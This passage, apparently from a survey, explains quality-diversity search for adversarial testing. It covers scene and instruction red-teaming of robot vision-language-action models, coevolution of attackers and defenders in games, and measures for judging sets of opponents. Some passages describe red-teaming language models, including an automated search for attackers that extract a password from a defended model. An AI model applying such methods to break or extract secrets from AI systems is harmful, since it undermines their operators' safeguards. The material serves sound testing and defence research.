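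All three methods found hundreds of usable scenes. On π0-FAST and OpenVLA-OFT, CMA-ES found about as many as Q-DEG, but its scenes clustered around a few arrangements. On π0.5, the hardest of the three models to break, Q-DEG found more than CMA-ES. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the stepping stones in Q-DEG's more varied archive. If that is right, quality-diversity search should become more useful as models improve and easy failures get rarer.

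The variety score is the average difference between scenes, computed by passing a picture of each scene through DINOv2, a separate image-recognition network. This is fairer than using Q-DEG's own descriptors, which would have favored Q-DEG. But the score measures how different the scenes look, and a model may fail for the same reason in two scenes that look very different.

The count of usable scenes is also a little too high. Each usable scene had produced a failure in at least a quarter of its runs. But when Zhao and colleagues reran π0.5 on some of the scenes from the random method, it failed only 22.6 percent of the time, so some of those scenes must have looked harder than they were. In the reruns of scenes from Q-DEG, it failed 62 percent of the time.

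They also tried drawing all 25 numbers evenly from their full ranges. On average, this produced no usable scenes for π0-FAST, 29 for OpenVLA-OFT and 179 for π0.5, because the models failed nearly every time. Extreme scenes are hard to avoid with 25 numbers, because the chance that none of them falls in the outermost tenth of its range is 0.9²⁵, or about 7 percent. Whether these models' failures are sparse and clustered, as *FATE-VLA* describes them, depends on how far the test scenes are from the training scenes. A strong model rarely fails close to the training scenes, but far from them it may fail almost everywhere, and then the difficulty is finding scenes in which it sometimes succeeds.

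### Training on successes

Zhao and colleagues then trained each model to imitate its own successful runs, so they needed no new human demonstrations. They held back 20 percent of the usable scenes from each method for testing. The table gives success rates in percent. The last row for each model averages four test sets: the default tasks and the held-back scenes from each of the three methods.

| Model | Tests | Before | After random | After CMA-ES | After Q-DEG |
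|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | Default tasks | 96.8 | 68.6 | 82.6 | 89.6 |
| | Random scenes | 29.2 | 39.4 | 37.8 | 48.7 |
| | Average of all four | 52.2 | 49.4 | 45.5 | 56.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Default tasks | 96.2 | 94.8 | 86.7 | 93.8 |
| | Random scenes | 56.3 | 82.3 | 68.8 | 78.1 |
| | Average of all four | 61.4 | 70.1 | 64.8 | 79.2 |
| π0.5 | Default tasks | 98.4 | 85.6 | 93.6 | 95.6 |
| | Random scenes | 77.4 | 78.0 | 83.3 | 88.1 |
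| | Average of all four | 67.2 | 68.7 | 79.1 | 80.9 |

Q-DEG had the best average for every model, though CMA-ES came close on π0.5. The averages are somewhat biased, because each method has an advantage on scenes of its own kind. On π0.5, for example, the model trained with CMA-ES did better on the CMA-ES scenes (69.2 to 58.0 percent), and the model trained with Q-DEG did better on the Q-DEG scenes (81.8 to 70.5 percent).

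The random scenes give a cleaner comparison between these two methods, since neither had trained on them. Q-DEG beat CMA-ES there on all three models, by 5 to 11 percentage points. On two of the models, it even beat training on random scenes. This is the best evidence here that varied failures make better training material than concentrated ones.

The evenly drawn scenes provide some further support. Zhao and colleagues also trained π0.5 on its successes in those scenes. The trained model averaged 75.7 percent over the four sets of tests, 7 points higher than with the random method, though Zhao and colleagues judged the two results comparable. The training drew on only about 179 usable scenes, but they were spread widely.

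Variety may not explain the whole difference. The methods had equal numbers of rollouts, but not a fixed number of successful runs to train on. On π0.5, Q-DEG found more usable scenes as well as more varied ones. A stricter experiment would train on the same number of successful runs from each method.

The gains also differ greatly between models. For π0-FAST, training with Q-DEG raised success only from 54.8 to 56.1 percent on the Q-DEG scenes and from 27.9 to 29.8 percent on the CMA-ES scenes. Most of the model's improvement came on the random scenes.

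Retraining made the models worse at the default tasks. Zhao and colleagues call the losses slight, but π0-FAST's failure rate rose from 3.2 to 10.4 percent with Q-DEG, and to 31.4 percent with the random method. Sage, the network controller in the previous section, also got worse at ordinary work after training on difficult cases. Whether retraining is worthwhile depends on how often the robot will meet unusual scenes. With Q-DEG, π0-FAST lost 7 points on the default tasks and gained about 8 on average across the three sets of difficult scenes. Retraining is therefore better if all four sets count equally, but a robot that met ordinary scenes more than about half the time would do slightly better without it. The other two models lost less than 3 points and gained much more.

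### From simulation to a real arm

To test whether the repairs carry over to a real robot, Zhao and colleagues built simulated copies of two simple tasks for a Kinova arm, grasping a bowl in the middle of a table and grasping a bowl next to a plate. They trained π0.5 on 40 simulated demonstrations of each task, searched for failures with 832 rollouts per method, and retrained the model on its successes. They gave the unrepaired model the same amount of extra training on the original demonstrations, so that longer training alone could not explain any advantage of the repaired models.

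Each version then had 20 attempts at each task on the real arm. An attempt succeeded if the gripper closed around the rim of the right bowl within three minutes; the arm did not have to carry the bowl. Zhao and colleagues report that the model repaired with Q-DEG outperformed the other three. With 20 attempts each, a gap of fewer than about six successes between two versions on one task could easily be due to chance.

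The unrepaired model often moved the gripper to the same empty patch of table, above and to the right of the bowl, while the model trained with CMA-ES often moved it below and to the right of the bowl. Both models seem to have learned to go to a particular place instead of locating the bowl. Training on scenes with the bowl in many places makes that habit less useful, and the model trained with Q-DEG reached the bowl more consistently.

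### Changing the instruction

The same group had already used a QD search, called Q-DIG, to vary the instruction while leaving the scene unchanged (Srikanth, Liang and colleagues, 2026, *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation*). Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, used a QD search to find varied prompts that make language models misbehave, and Q-DIG extends that approach to robots.

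Q-DIG's archive has eight cells, one for each style of wording, such as step-by-step instructions. A language model that can also see a picture of the scene writes new instructions in a chosen style, and a language model acting as judge checks which style each one fits. The robot model then attempts the task several times. The quality score is the variance of the result, which for a failure rate *p* is

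$$p(1-p)$$

This score is highest when the robot fails half the time and zero when it always fails or always succeeds. Like the rule in Q-DEG, it excludes hopeless cases, but it falls gradually as the failure rate rises above half instead of dropping from its maximum to zero after one more failed run.

Srikanth and colleagues compared Q-DIG with two simpler methods. The first, Rephrase, asked a language model to reword the instruction. The second, Embodied Red Teaming, built on instructions that had already caused failures but did not aim for particular styles. On the LIBERO tasks, Q-DIG filled 97 percent of its cells, compared with 36 percent for Rephrase and 33 percent for Embodied Red Teaming. This comparison favors Q-DIG, since only Q-DIG aimed for those eight styles. The three sets of instructions were about equally varied by a measure based on shared words, but Q-DIG's varied more by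 a measure based on meaning.

The instructions also had to be ones a person might give. Forty volunteers ranked one instruction from each method by how human it sounded, with 1 as the best rank. Q-DIG averaged 1.67, Rephrase 2.10 and Embodied Red Teaming 2.24. But when the volunteers rated each instruction on a seven-point scale, Q-DIG did not score significantly higher than Rephrase.

To repair the models, Srikanth and colleagues kept the original 50 demonstrations of each task and attached new instructions to most of them. The table shows average success rates in percent on the original instructions and on new ones that the models had not trained on.

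| Model | Before | After Rephrase | After Embodied Red Teaming | After Q-DIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 76.9 | 55.8 | 87.3 | 82.1 |
| π0.5 | 76.8 | 82.6 | 82.4 | 82.3 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 33.9 | 42.5 | 36.8 | 49.4 |

Q-DIG improved all three models, but it was clearly the best method for only one of them. The neutral comparison, which favored Q-DEG, also gave mixed results here. On unseen instructions from Rephrase, OpenVLA-OFT did better after Embodied Red Teaming than after Q-DIG, π0.5 did equally well after either, and GR00T did much better after Q-DIG. Varied wording therefore looks useful, but the evidence that a QD search is the best way to get it is much weaker here than it was for Q-DEG. *Uncovering Linguistic Fragility in Vision-Language-Action Models via Diversity-Aware Red Teaming* (Tong, He and colleagues, 2026) describes another search for varied wordings that make such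 models fail.

On a real arm, OpenVLA-OFT pushed a Coke can successfully in 9 of 10 attempts with the original instruction, but failed all 10 with one of Q-DIG's rewordings. The same rewording had produced 4 successes in 10 attempts in simulation, so the problem had appeared there, but less severely. After Srikanth and colleagues retrained the model with other instructions from Q-DIG, it succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts with that wording. With a second unseen wording, it went from 8 successes to 9, which could be chance.

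### How far the results reach

Srikanth and colleagues avoided LIBERO-Spatial, the task set Q-DEG used, because they found that models could solve it from the images alone. Each task begins with its own arrangement of objects, so a model can recognize the task from the picture and ignore the instruction. This may explain why models with near-perfect scores failed so often once Q-DEG rearranged the table. If many of the failures come from this shortcut, training on varied scenes would help mainly by making the shortcut useless, and models that learned from less predictable scenes might gain less.

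Newer models may also behave differently. Neither team tested Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Google DeepMind introduced in November 2026 and which InfoQ's *DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 Aims to Make Robots Safer* (2026) describes as designed to be more reliable in unstructured surroundings.

Both methods arrange the table or write the instruction before the robot starts, and nothing in the scene then works against the robot, whereas an intruder who finds one route closed will look for another. The held-back scenes and instructions all came from searches against the original models, so they can't show how easily a new search would find failures in the repaired models. Repeating the same search after retraining, with the same number of rollouts, would better indicate how long a repair might last against an opponent who adapts.

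## Evolving both sides of a simulated battle

Repeating a search after every repair amounts to evolving both sides in turn. Suppose the firm reprograms its patrol robot whenever a search finds new ways past it. The first archive holds intruders who beat the robot's original schedule. Those who relied on a gap in that schedule fail once the firm closes it. The search may also have discarded an intruder who would do well against the new schedule, because another in the same cell did better against the old one.

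A one-sided search can produce narrow results, as in Core War, a 1984 programming game in which small programs share a computer's memory and try to crash each other. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) ran a separate MAP-Elites search against each of 294 human-written programs. Together, the evolved programs beat or tied with 96.3 percent of the human-written ones, but a single evolved program beat or tied with only 27.9 percent on average.

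Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites (GAME) is a QD algorithm that evolves both sides. Anne, Syrkis and colleagues developed it at the IT University of Copenhagen and armasuisse Science and Technology, the research arm of the Swiss defense procurement agency, which funded the work (*Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites*, 2025). On their project page (April 2026), they also object that holding one side fixed requires the tester to already know a good opponent and prevents either side from forcing the other to improve.

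A procurement agency may also have no finished system to hold fixed. In *Play today, win tomorrow* (2023), which predates GAME, armasuisse explained that war games between people are too few and too hard to repeat for statistical analysis. It hoped to use automated games between programs to find new tactics and identify the critical requirements for equipment it had yet to buy.

### Sharing solutions between opponents

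Running a separate MAP-Elites search against each of many opponents would take a lot of computation. GAME reduces it by treating the opponents as related tasks, an idea that Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Glenn Maguire introduced in *Quality Diversity for Multi-task Optimization* (2020). In their multi-task MAP-Elites, each cell of the archive represents a task instead of a kind of behavior and keeps the best solution found for that task. The algorithm creates a new solution by combining and mutating two elites from anywhere in the archive. It then draws several tasks at random and tests the solution on the one most like the first parent's task, where the solution has a better chance of beating the current elite.

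Anne and Mouret (2023), in *Multi-Task Multi-Behavior MAP-Elites*, gave each task its own small archive to store several solutions that behave differently. They tested this on a simulated humanoid robot that has a fault in one leg and must steady itself against a nearby wall. They made two tasks from each of 100 situations, one for the right hand alone and one for both hands. A solution had to keep the robot up for 10 seconds, and two solutions counted as different if the hands touched different 20-centimeter squares of the wall. Each method had 25,000 simulations, or 125 per task.

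| Method | Tasks solved | Solutions per solved task |
|---|---|---|
| Shared search over all tasks | 67.8% | 10.2 |
| Evenly spaced hand positions | 57.9% | 3.4 |
| Separate MAP-Elites for each task | 47.1% | 4.9 |
| Random sampling | 47.0% | 4.9 |

Anne and Mouret suspect that 125 simulations were too few for the separate searches to get beyond random sampling. The shared search could start from solutions to other tasks. Starting from existing solutions should also work with opponents, since an intruder who gets past one patrol schedule will often get past a similar one.

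### Twenty generations

GAME uses this shared search within each generation. The two sides, Blue and Red, take turns to evolve:

1. Create 100 Blue players at random. They serve as fixed opponents.
2. Give each opponent an archive with 25 cells, which will hold the Red players that do well against it.
3. Pick an opponent at random, and make a new Red player by altering or combining elites from any of the 100 archives.
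4. Let the two fight, record the score and a video, and decide whether the Red player gets a place in that opponent's archive.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the generation has used 100,000 battles.
6. Pool the Red elites, of which there are at most 2,500. Sort them into 100 groups by behavior and take the best from each group.
7. Change sides. The 100 chosen Red players become the fixed opponents, and Blue evolves against them. The previous 100 Blue players fight them first, so Blue's new archives don't start empty.

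A run of 20 generations takes about 2 million battles, with ten generations for each side.

Step 6 may select a player only because it faced the weakest opponent, since players in the same group earned their scores against different opponents. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026), from the same research group, uses tournament results to choose the opponents instead.

### Descriptors from video

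A few handmade measurements can't easily sum up a battle between hundreds of units, so Anne and colleagues computed the descriptor from the video. They took five evenly spaced frames from each battle. CLIP, an image model trained on pictures and their captions, turned each frame into 512 numbers, which makes 2,560 numbers per battle. The distance between two descriptors *b* and *b′* is

$$\mathrm{dist}(b,b')=1-\frac{b\cdot b'}{\lVert b\rVert\,\lVert b'\rVert}$$

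This measures how much the two lists of numbers differ in direction. It is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles.

A grid can't cover a 2,560-dimensional behavior space, and nobody knows in advance where to place Voronoi cells in it. GAME therefore fixes only the number of cells and lets their positions change. Until an archive is full, every new player gets its own cell. After that, GAME checks whether the new player's behavior is farther from its nearest stored behavior than the two closest stored behaviors are from each other. If it is, the new player replaces one of those two, regardless of score. Otherwise, it replaces the elite of the cell it falls into only if it scores higher.

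Suppose an archive has three cells and the descriptor is an intruder's average speed. The stored intruders move at 0.5, 1.0 and 3.0 meters per second. A new one moves at 2.0, which is 1.0 away from its nearest neighbors, while the closest stored pair is only 0.5 apart. The new intruder therefore replaces one of that pair, the one at 1.0, because it is nearer to the rest of the archive than the one at 0.5. The closest pair is now 1.0 apart, so an intruder at 2.2 is no longer different enough to be added for its novelty and must outscore the one at 2.0 to enter.

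The algorithm removes the intruder at 1.0 even if it had the best score in the archive. In exchange, the tester doesn't have to guess how different a behavior must be to count as new, as they would in novelty search with a growing archive. The required distance rises automatically as the archive spreads out.

Anne and colleagues tested the growing archive in a later experiment with wrestling robots. It covered 38.8 percent of a map of behaviors, compared with 30.8 percent for an archive with Voronoi cells fixed in advance. The fixed archive filled an average of 4.6 of its 20 cells per opponent, though its best wrestlers were about as good as the growing archive's.

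They also checked whether five frames were enough by repeating the selection of opponents from one finished archive with up to 50 frames. With five frames or more, about 40 percent of the choices matched the original choices. Choices based on random descriptors matched significantly less often. The grouping step is partly random, so even the same descriptors can lead to different choices.

### Armies that share one tree

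The battles took place in Parabellum, a game with a top-down map. *Harnessing Language for Coordination* (Anne, Syrkis and colleagues, 2024) had used it to test whether a person could command up to 2,000 units by instructing a language model. That version had three types of unit, each with an advantage over another. Archers hit slow spearmen from a distance, cavalry reach archers before being killed, and spearmen outlast cavalry in close combat. The GAME experiments added healers and grenadiers. Grenadiers' attacks harm every unit nearby, including those on their own side.

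Each side had 160 units, 32 of each type. The map was 100 meters wide, and a unit could see only 15 meters. A battle lasted 100 steps, and at each step a unit could move, stand still, attack an enemy or heal an ally. A side's score was the total health the other side lost.

A *behavior tree*, a branching list of conditions and actions, controlled the units. Each unit works through the tree in order until it finds an action it can carry out. With a very simple tree, a unit might attack any enemy within reach, otherwise heal a wounded ally within reach, and otherwise walk toward a target position that the whole side shares. All 160 units on a side use the same tree, so the tree needs conditions such as "if I am an archer" to make different types of unit behave differently. GAME changes a tree by deleting, adding or altering parts, or by copying in a branch from another tree.

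People can read such trees more easily than neural networks. This matters to armasuisse, which wrote in 2023 that decision-makers need to know both which tactic is most promising and why it works. But a tree in these experiments could have up to 100 conditions and actions, and trees that large are hard to follow.

### What each part of the method contributes

Anne and colleagues ran several versions of GAME three times each. After each run, they played 1,000 of its Red players against 1,000 of its Blue players.

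To keep the trees readable, one version compared players by damage and preferred the smaller tree only when damage was equal. The version that scored damage alone produced significantly stronger players with more complex behavior. Anne and colleagues conclude that the preference for small trees had removed stepping stones, which are branches that did nothing yet but could have become useful after further mutations. A tester who wants readable adversaries might do better to simplify the trees after the search.

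In a quality-only version, each opponent's archive kept a single player. Variety and QD-score fell sharply, and one of the three runs stopped producing new challenges after eight generations.

The opposite version ignored damage and kept only unfamiliar behavior. It had slightly more variety than the full method and a slightly lower QD-score. The close QD-scores don't show that its players could compete with those from the full method, because each version's players fought only opponents from the same run, and a player can score well against weak opponents.

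The versions also differed in how long they kept producing new challenges. Anne and colleagues counted a player as a new challenge if its battles ranked the other side's players in an order that no earlier generation had produced. About 80 percent of players met this test in the second and third generations, but only about 60 percent did by the end. In a version without the head start from earlier players, the share stayed near 90 percent throughout. That version did not have the greatest variety or the strongest players, so new challenges were not necessarily hard. The test is also easy to pass, because a swap between two of the 1,000 ranked players is enough, so the differences between versions are more informative than the percentages.

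Another comparison replaced the video with two handcrafted descriptors, the evolving side's average remaining health and the length of the battle. This produced much less variety, and the amount differed more from run to run. Anne and colleagues think the players were strong nonetheless because both descriptors are closely related to winning, so searching for variety in them also improves play. The length of the trial may have helped in the same way in the predator-prey study by Gomes and colleagues.

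The comparison of variety favors the video version because Anne and colleagues measured variety on a map made from the same CLIP numbers that version used for its search. The map also captured only about a third of the variation in those numbers. They acknowledge that video may not show every kind of novelty. A good compromise for a tester might be to search with video descriptors and then sort the results by measurements an engineer can interpret.

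### Archers and healers

One run of the damage-only version produced what Anne and colleagues describe as an arms race. Over the generations, a growing number of Red trees included an order to attack the weakest enemy archer, and a growing number of Blue trees included an order to heal archers. Healing archers is of little use until the other side targets them, so a search against a fixed Red side that never targeted archers would have been unlikely to find this defense.

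The pattern appeared in only one of the three runs. The two orders became common over the same generations, which fits the explanation but doesn't prove that one caused the other. A direct test would be to evolve Blue again from the same point against Red players that don't single out archers, and see whether healing still spreads.

In every run of the version that preferred small trees, the units also came to attack either a random enemy or the farthest one within reach. Anne and colleagues explain that choosing at random prevents many units from wasting their attacks on one enemy, while attacking far away keeps grenadiers from hurting their own side. A habit that appears in several independent runs is more likely to result from the rules than from chance.

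The game limits how far these results generalize. The two sides have the same units and the same kind of starting area, whereas a robot and an intruder have different abilities and goals. When the sides are unequal, one may become so strong that nothing the other tries changes the outcome, so the outcomes no longer guide the search. Every battle also used the same random seed, which made comparisons fair but allowed players to adapt to one sequence of chance events.

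### Wrestlers and card decks

Anne and colleagues have since applied GAME to two other contests and compared it with one-sided searches that had the same total budget. In the first, they evolved the bodies of soft robots made from a five-by-five grid of blocks. Some blocks swell and shrink in a fixed rhythm, so the robot's shape alone determines how it moves. Two robots start at opposite edges of an arena, and each one's score is the share of time it is closer to the center than its opponent. The scores add up to 1, so a robot that hardly moves can get a perfect score against one that moves even less.

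The one-sided search evolved robots against a fixed set of random opponents. It covered more of the behavior map than GAME, 42.5 percent compared with 38.8 percent, but GAME's best robots were significantly stronger in a tournament and also faster. Once a robot can beat a slow opponent to the center, it gains nothing by getting faster, whereas GAME kept supplying faster opponents.

The wrestlers improved during the arms race, but no new body types emerged. When Anne and colleagues sorted the bodies from one run into five types, all five had already appeared in the first generation. They attribute this partly to the small range of possible bodies.

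In the second contest, GAME built 30-card decks for a simulated version of the card game *Hearthstone*. A simple program played the cards, and the score was the average difference in the two players' remaining life over 50 games. The one-sided search was ordinary MAP-Elites, run against the other side's starting deck. Both methods used two descriptors, the average cost of a deck's cards and how much the cost varied.

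The five pairs of character classes gave ten comparisons, one for each side of each pair. MAP-Elites filled an average of about two-thirds of the map against the starting decks, and GAME filled about one-third. GAME had to divide its 1,000 cells among 50 opponents, and it often stored similar decks for several of them. Its best decks averaged 25.8 out of 30 against the starting decks, compared with 26.3 for MAP-Elites. But when the two methods' decks played each other, GAME's were significantly better in seven of the ten comparisons, with no significant difference in the other three.

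The better method therefore depends on whether the opponent will change. A firm that wants to know how people could get past this year's robot should keep the robot fixed and use the whole search budget against it. GAME is more useful if the robot's software will change before the next test, or if the firm is still choosing between designs.

The program that played the cards also influenced the result. It ignored combinations of cards and focused on the creatures in play, so every evolved deck contained at least 26 creature cards. A better player might have favored different decks. Adversaries evolved against a crude simulation of a robot may likewise depend on the simulation's crudeness.

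Anne and colleagues also replayed finished card tournaments with a new random seed to see how much the seed mattered. The rankings hardly changed, with correlations of at least 0.987. Scores shifted more in the equivalent check on Parabellum, where each score came from a single battle.

The project page also includes Pong, a cat-and-mouse chase and a chase between teams. The two sides in a chase have different goals, so the chases are somewhat less symmetric than Parabellum.

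### Language models that write both sides

*Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025) replaces random mutation with a language model. Its Quality-Diversity Self-Play algorithm keeps an archive of programs for each side and doesn't need predefined descriptors. The model receives a program from each side, the result of their match and some similar programs, then writes a new program meant to differ from them. If the model rates the new program as novel, it goes into the archive. Otherwise, it replaces the most similar program only if it performs better.

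The test was a chase in which the pursuer is faster but can't turn sharply. Each method generated 250 programs per side and ran every pairing 100 times from random starting positions. The programs ranged from simple rules of thumb to planning algorithms that predict where the opponent will go.

Quality-Diversity Self-Play had the highest average QD-score. A version that selected only for novelty covered many kinds of program but produced poor evaders, while a version that only improved one program per side produced strong players but fewer kinds. In a tournament of each method's best players, only Quality-Diversity Self-Play did well on both sides, but the differences were not statistically significant. Even a control version that was given no results wrote good pursuers, probably because the model had learned such methods from textbooks and published code.

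The archive measures similarity between the programs' text, not their behavior. Two programs that look quite different could drive the same way and both keep a place. GAME avoids this by comparing what happened in the battle.

Dharna and colleagues also tried a game in which attackers attempt to extract a password from a language model with seven levels of defense. The control version could not beat the fifth level or any later one. The three versions that used results found attackers that beat each of the first six levels, but none beat the seventh, which combined several earlier defenses. Quality-Diversity Self-Play again had the highest QD-score, this time by a statistically significant margin.

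The language model then wrote new defenses. Each defense had to keep answering harmless questions, so it couldn't win by refusing everything. Within ten rounds, every method had found defenses that stopped all 18 attackers chosen from the earlier search. Dharna and colleagues suggest that automated self-play would probably close such holes as soon as it found them. But all 18 attackers predated the new defenses, just as the test scenes for the robot models predated the repairs to those models.

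### Playing against every earlier champion

The narrow Core War programs at the start of this section came from a single round of search. In the full Digital Red Queen method, Kumar and colleagues continued for many rounds and let each new program face all the earlier champions at once. The champion of round *t* is

$$w_t=\arg\max_w\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Fitness}(w;\{w_0,\ldots,w_{t-1}\})\big]$$

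where *w*₀ is the program that starts the run, and the average is over repeated battles with different random seeds. A program's fitness is higher the longer it survives and the sooner its opponents crash. Within each round, a language model makes the mutations, and MAP-Elites sorts the results by how many processes a program starts and how much memory it uses.

Kumar and colleagues started this process from 96 human-written programs and tested the champions on 317 human-written opponents they had not trained against. The champions beat or tied with a growing share of these opponents over successive rounds, and one evolved program beat or tied with 84.5 percent of them. Gradual exposure to more opponents reduced the overfitting that was common after a single round.

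Training against old opponents also reduced cycling in the two-sided search. Kumar and colleagues counted groups of three champions in which each beat one of the others, as in rock-paper-scissors. They found 77 percent fewer of these groups when programs trained against up to ten previous champions instead of only the latest.

Variety within a run was useful even though each round needed only one winner. When Kumar and colleagues put all the candidates in a single cell, so that only the best survived, the search produced worse programs, especially in later rounds. Champions from different runs behaved more and more alike, although their code remained just as different. This convergence was weak and showed up only across many runs. It suits someone who wants a strong all-round opponent, but a tester looking for many kinds of adversary should keep the archives from every round as well as the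 champions.

GAME takes its fixed opponents only from the previous generation, so it could lose old tactics and evolve them again later. Evolving against 100 different opponents at once should make this less likely. Testers could reduce the risk further by reserving some of the 100 places for players from much earlier generations.

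## Measuring whether a set of opponents is strong and varied

Coverage and QD-score summarize an archive well when every solution in it faced the same test, but they can mislead in a contest, where solutions may face different opponents. An intruder who gets in nine times out of ten may be very good or may have met a weak patrol. Anne and colleagues point out that weak players are easier to find than strong ones, so an ordinary QD search tends to keep players that did well against weak opponents.

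Differences in an intruder's measured behavior can also come from the robot it faces. Suppose an intruder walks slowly until the robot turns toward them, then sprints. This intruder is slow against a robot that never notices anything and fast against an alert one. A single policy could therefore fill two cells, and the archive would look more varied than it is.

In a follow-up study to GAME, the algorithm that evolves both sides in turn, Anne and colleagues compared methods by holding a tournament among the final players from each one. Every Red player met every Blue player, so that everyone on a side faced the same opponents. The researchers computed six measures from the results.

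### Six measures on a small table

Suppose Red has three intruders and Blue has three patrol programs. The table shows the share of rollouts in which each intruder gets in. Blue's score is the remaining share, and a score above 0.5 counts as a win.

| | Patrol 1 | Patrol 2 | Patrol 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Intruder A** | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| **Intruder B** | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| **Intruder C** | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

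Write *f*(*r*, *b*) for the score of Red player *r* against Blue player *b*, *S* for the set of Red players being judged, and *T* for all the Blue players in the tournament. The *win rate* of a set is that of its best member:

$$\text{Win rate}(S)=\max_{r\in S}\frac{\#\{b\in T: f(r,b)>0.5\}}{|T|}$$

A and C each beat patrols 1 and 3, so the win rate here is 2/3.

The *Elo rank* uses the rating system from chess, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. The program sorts all the players on one side by rating, converts each place to a percentage, and takes the set's best:

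$$\text{Elo rank}(S)=\max_{r\in S}\ \text{percentile of } r\text{'s rating}$$

Anne and colleagues included Elo because it is supposed to give more credit for beating a few strong opponents than for beating many weak ones. It can hardly do that in a complete tournament. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, proved that fully fitted Elo ratings reproduce each player's total number of wins. So when two players have faced the same opponents, the one with more wins gets the higher rating, regardless of which opponents it beat. B is the only intruder to beat patrol 2, the strongest of the three, yet fitted ratings put B about 270 points below A and C. In such a tournament, Elo rank and win rate can disagree only because of ties, or because a program updates the ratings match by match and stops before they settle. Their close agreement in the experiments is therefore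 weak evidence for either measure.

*Robustness* is the best worst result of any single member:

$$\text{Robustness}(S)=\max_{r\in S}\ \min_{b\in T} f(r,b)$$

The worst results are 0.2 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.4 for C, so the set's robustness is 0.4.

*Expertise* reverses the order. For each opponent, take the score of the member that does best against it, then take the lowest of those scores:

$$\text{Expertise}(S)=\min_{b\in T}\ \max_{r\in S} f(r,b)$$

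The best scores against the three patrols are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so expertise is 0.7. Red can achieve this only by knowing which patrol is on duty and sending the right intruder. If Red doesn't know, it can still do better than 0.4 by choosing at random. Sending A 25 percent of the time, B 46 percent and C 29 percent gives an average of about 0.54 against every patrol. Game theorists call this average the value of the game, and it always lies between robustness and expertise. Anne and colleagues do not compute it, but they suggest that measures from game theory could help improve their own.

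*Coverage by ranking* replaces an intruder's scores with the order in which it finds its opponents difficult. From hardest to easiest, A's order is 2, 3, 1, B's is 1, 3, 2 and C's is 2, 1, 3. The program pools the players from every method, sorts them into groups with similar orders, and counts the groups in which the set has a member:

$$\text{Coverage}(S)=\frac{\#\{\text{groups containing a member of } S\}}{|S|}$$

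The number of groups equals the number of players in a set, so a set with one player in every group scores 100 percent.

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) introduced this idea in *Enhanced POET* to judge whether a newly generated obstacle course posed a new challenge for simulated walkers. A walker that keeps one leg raised wastes energy on flat ground and comes last, but it may come first on a course full of stumps because it can step over them. The stumps change the order of the walkers, so the course counts as new. Wang and colleagues also clipped very high and very low scores before ranking, because a walker learns little from a course that is far too easy or far too hard. The GAME study does not clip scores, so an intruder with scores of 0.03, 0.01 and 0.02 has the same ranking as A and adds just as much to coverage.

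The *adversarial QD-score* is the size of the smallest group of opponents that can make every member of the set lose at least once:

$$\text{AQD}(S)=\min\{|U| : U\subseteq T,\ \text{every } r\in S \text{ has some } b\in U \text{ with } f(r,b)<0.5\}$$

Patrol 2 beats A and C, and either of the other two patrols beats B. No single patrol beats all three intruders, so the score is 2. If an intruder never lost to any patrol, no group of patrols could beat all three intruders, and the score would be undefined.

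### Choosing the next generation's opponents

The same tournament results can also guide the search. In this study, each generation of GAME ended with up to 1,000 elites, 20 for each of 50 fixed opponents, and had to choose 50 of them as opponents for the other side. Anne and colleagues compared four ways of choosing:

- **Behavior**, the original method, groups the elites by how their matches looked and takes the best from each group.
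- **Random** picks 50 elites without looking at either their results or their behavior.
- **Ranking** plays every elite against all 50 current opponents, groups the elites by the order in which they find those opponents difficult, and takes the best from each group.
- **Pareto** plays the same matches but treats the 50 results as 50 separate objectives. It prefers elites that no other elite matches against every opponent and beats against at least one.

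Suppose a fourth intruder, D, scores 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 against the three patrols. C does better against all of them, so Pareto selects C over D. But D's order of difficulty is 1, 2, 3, which no other intruder shares, so ranking might keep D as a new kind of challenge. D would be a weak opponent now but could be a stepping stone to a better one. Pareto did slightly worse than ranking in the experiments, and Anne and colleagues suspect that Pareto concentrates a little too much on quality.

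Playing 1,000 elites against 50 opponents adds 50,000 matches per generation to the 100,000 that the search uses. The algorithm reuses at most 2,500 of these extra matches to give the next generation a head start. To keep the comparison fair, Anne and colleagues gave the behavior and random versions another 50,000 matches per generation for searching, so every run used 1.5 million in total.

Measuring the results takes even more computation. With 20 runs of each method, 4,000 players on each side entered the final tournament. Each contest therefore took 16 million matches, more than ten complete runs use. Anne and colleagues doubt that choosing opponents requires the full tournament, and they leave less demanding versions to future work. One possibility is to predict results without playing matches. Kumar and colleagues trained a simple model to predict, from the text of a Core War program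 alone, how well it would do against a large collection of human-written programs. The predictions explained 46 percent of the variation. That might be enough to skip matches for clearly weak players, but not to choose between good ones.

### Pong and two chases

The players in all three contests were small neural networks. In Pong, the ball gets 5 percent faster with each return, and a player's score is its share of the points, or 0.5 if nobody scores. In cat-and-mouse, the cat moves twice as fast as the mouse but can't turn sharply, and it has five seconds to get within 20 centimeters of the mouse. In the third contest, two pursuers chase two evaders at equal speed around a walled arena with an obstacle in the middle, and the pursuers win only if they catch both evaders.

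The table shows the median over 20 runs for the original behavior method, followed by the median for ranking.

| Side | Win rate | Robustness | Coverage | Expertise | Adversarial QD-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, left | 54% → 60% | 0 → 0 | 54% → 40% | 0.50 → 0.50 | 2 → 3 |
| Pong, right | 58% → 64% | 0 → 0 | 44% → 49% | 0.50 → 0.50 | 2 → 3 |
| Cat | 42% → 57% | 0.35 → 0.40 | 48% → 58% | 0.47 → 0.81 | 1 → 2 |
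| Mouse | 85% → 87% | 0.18 → 0.17 | 47% → 62% | 0.53 → 0.55 | 2 → 3 |
| Pursuers | 38% → 48% | 0.13 → 0.14 | 54% → 52% | 0.49 → 0.58 | 1 → 1.5 |
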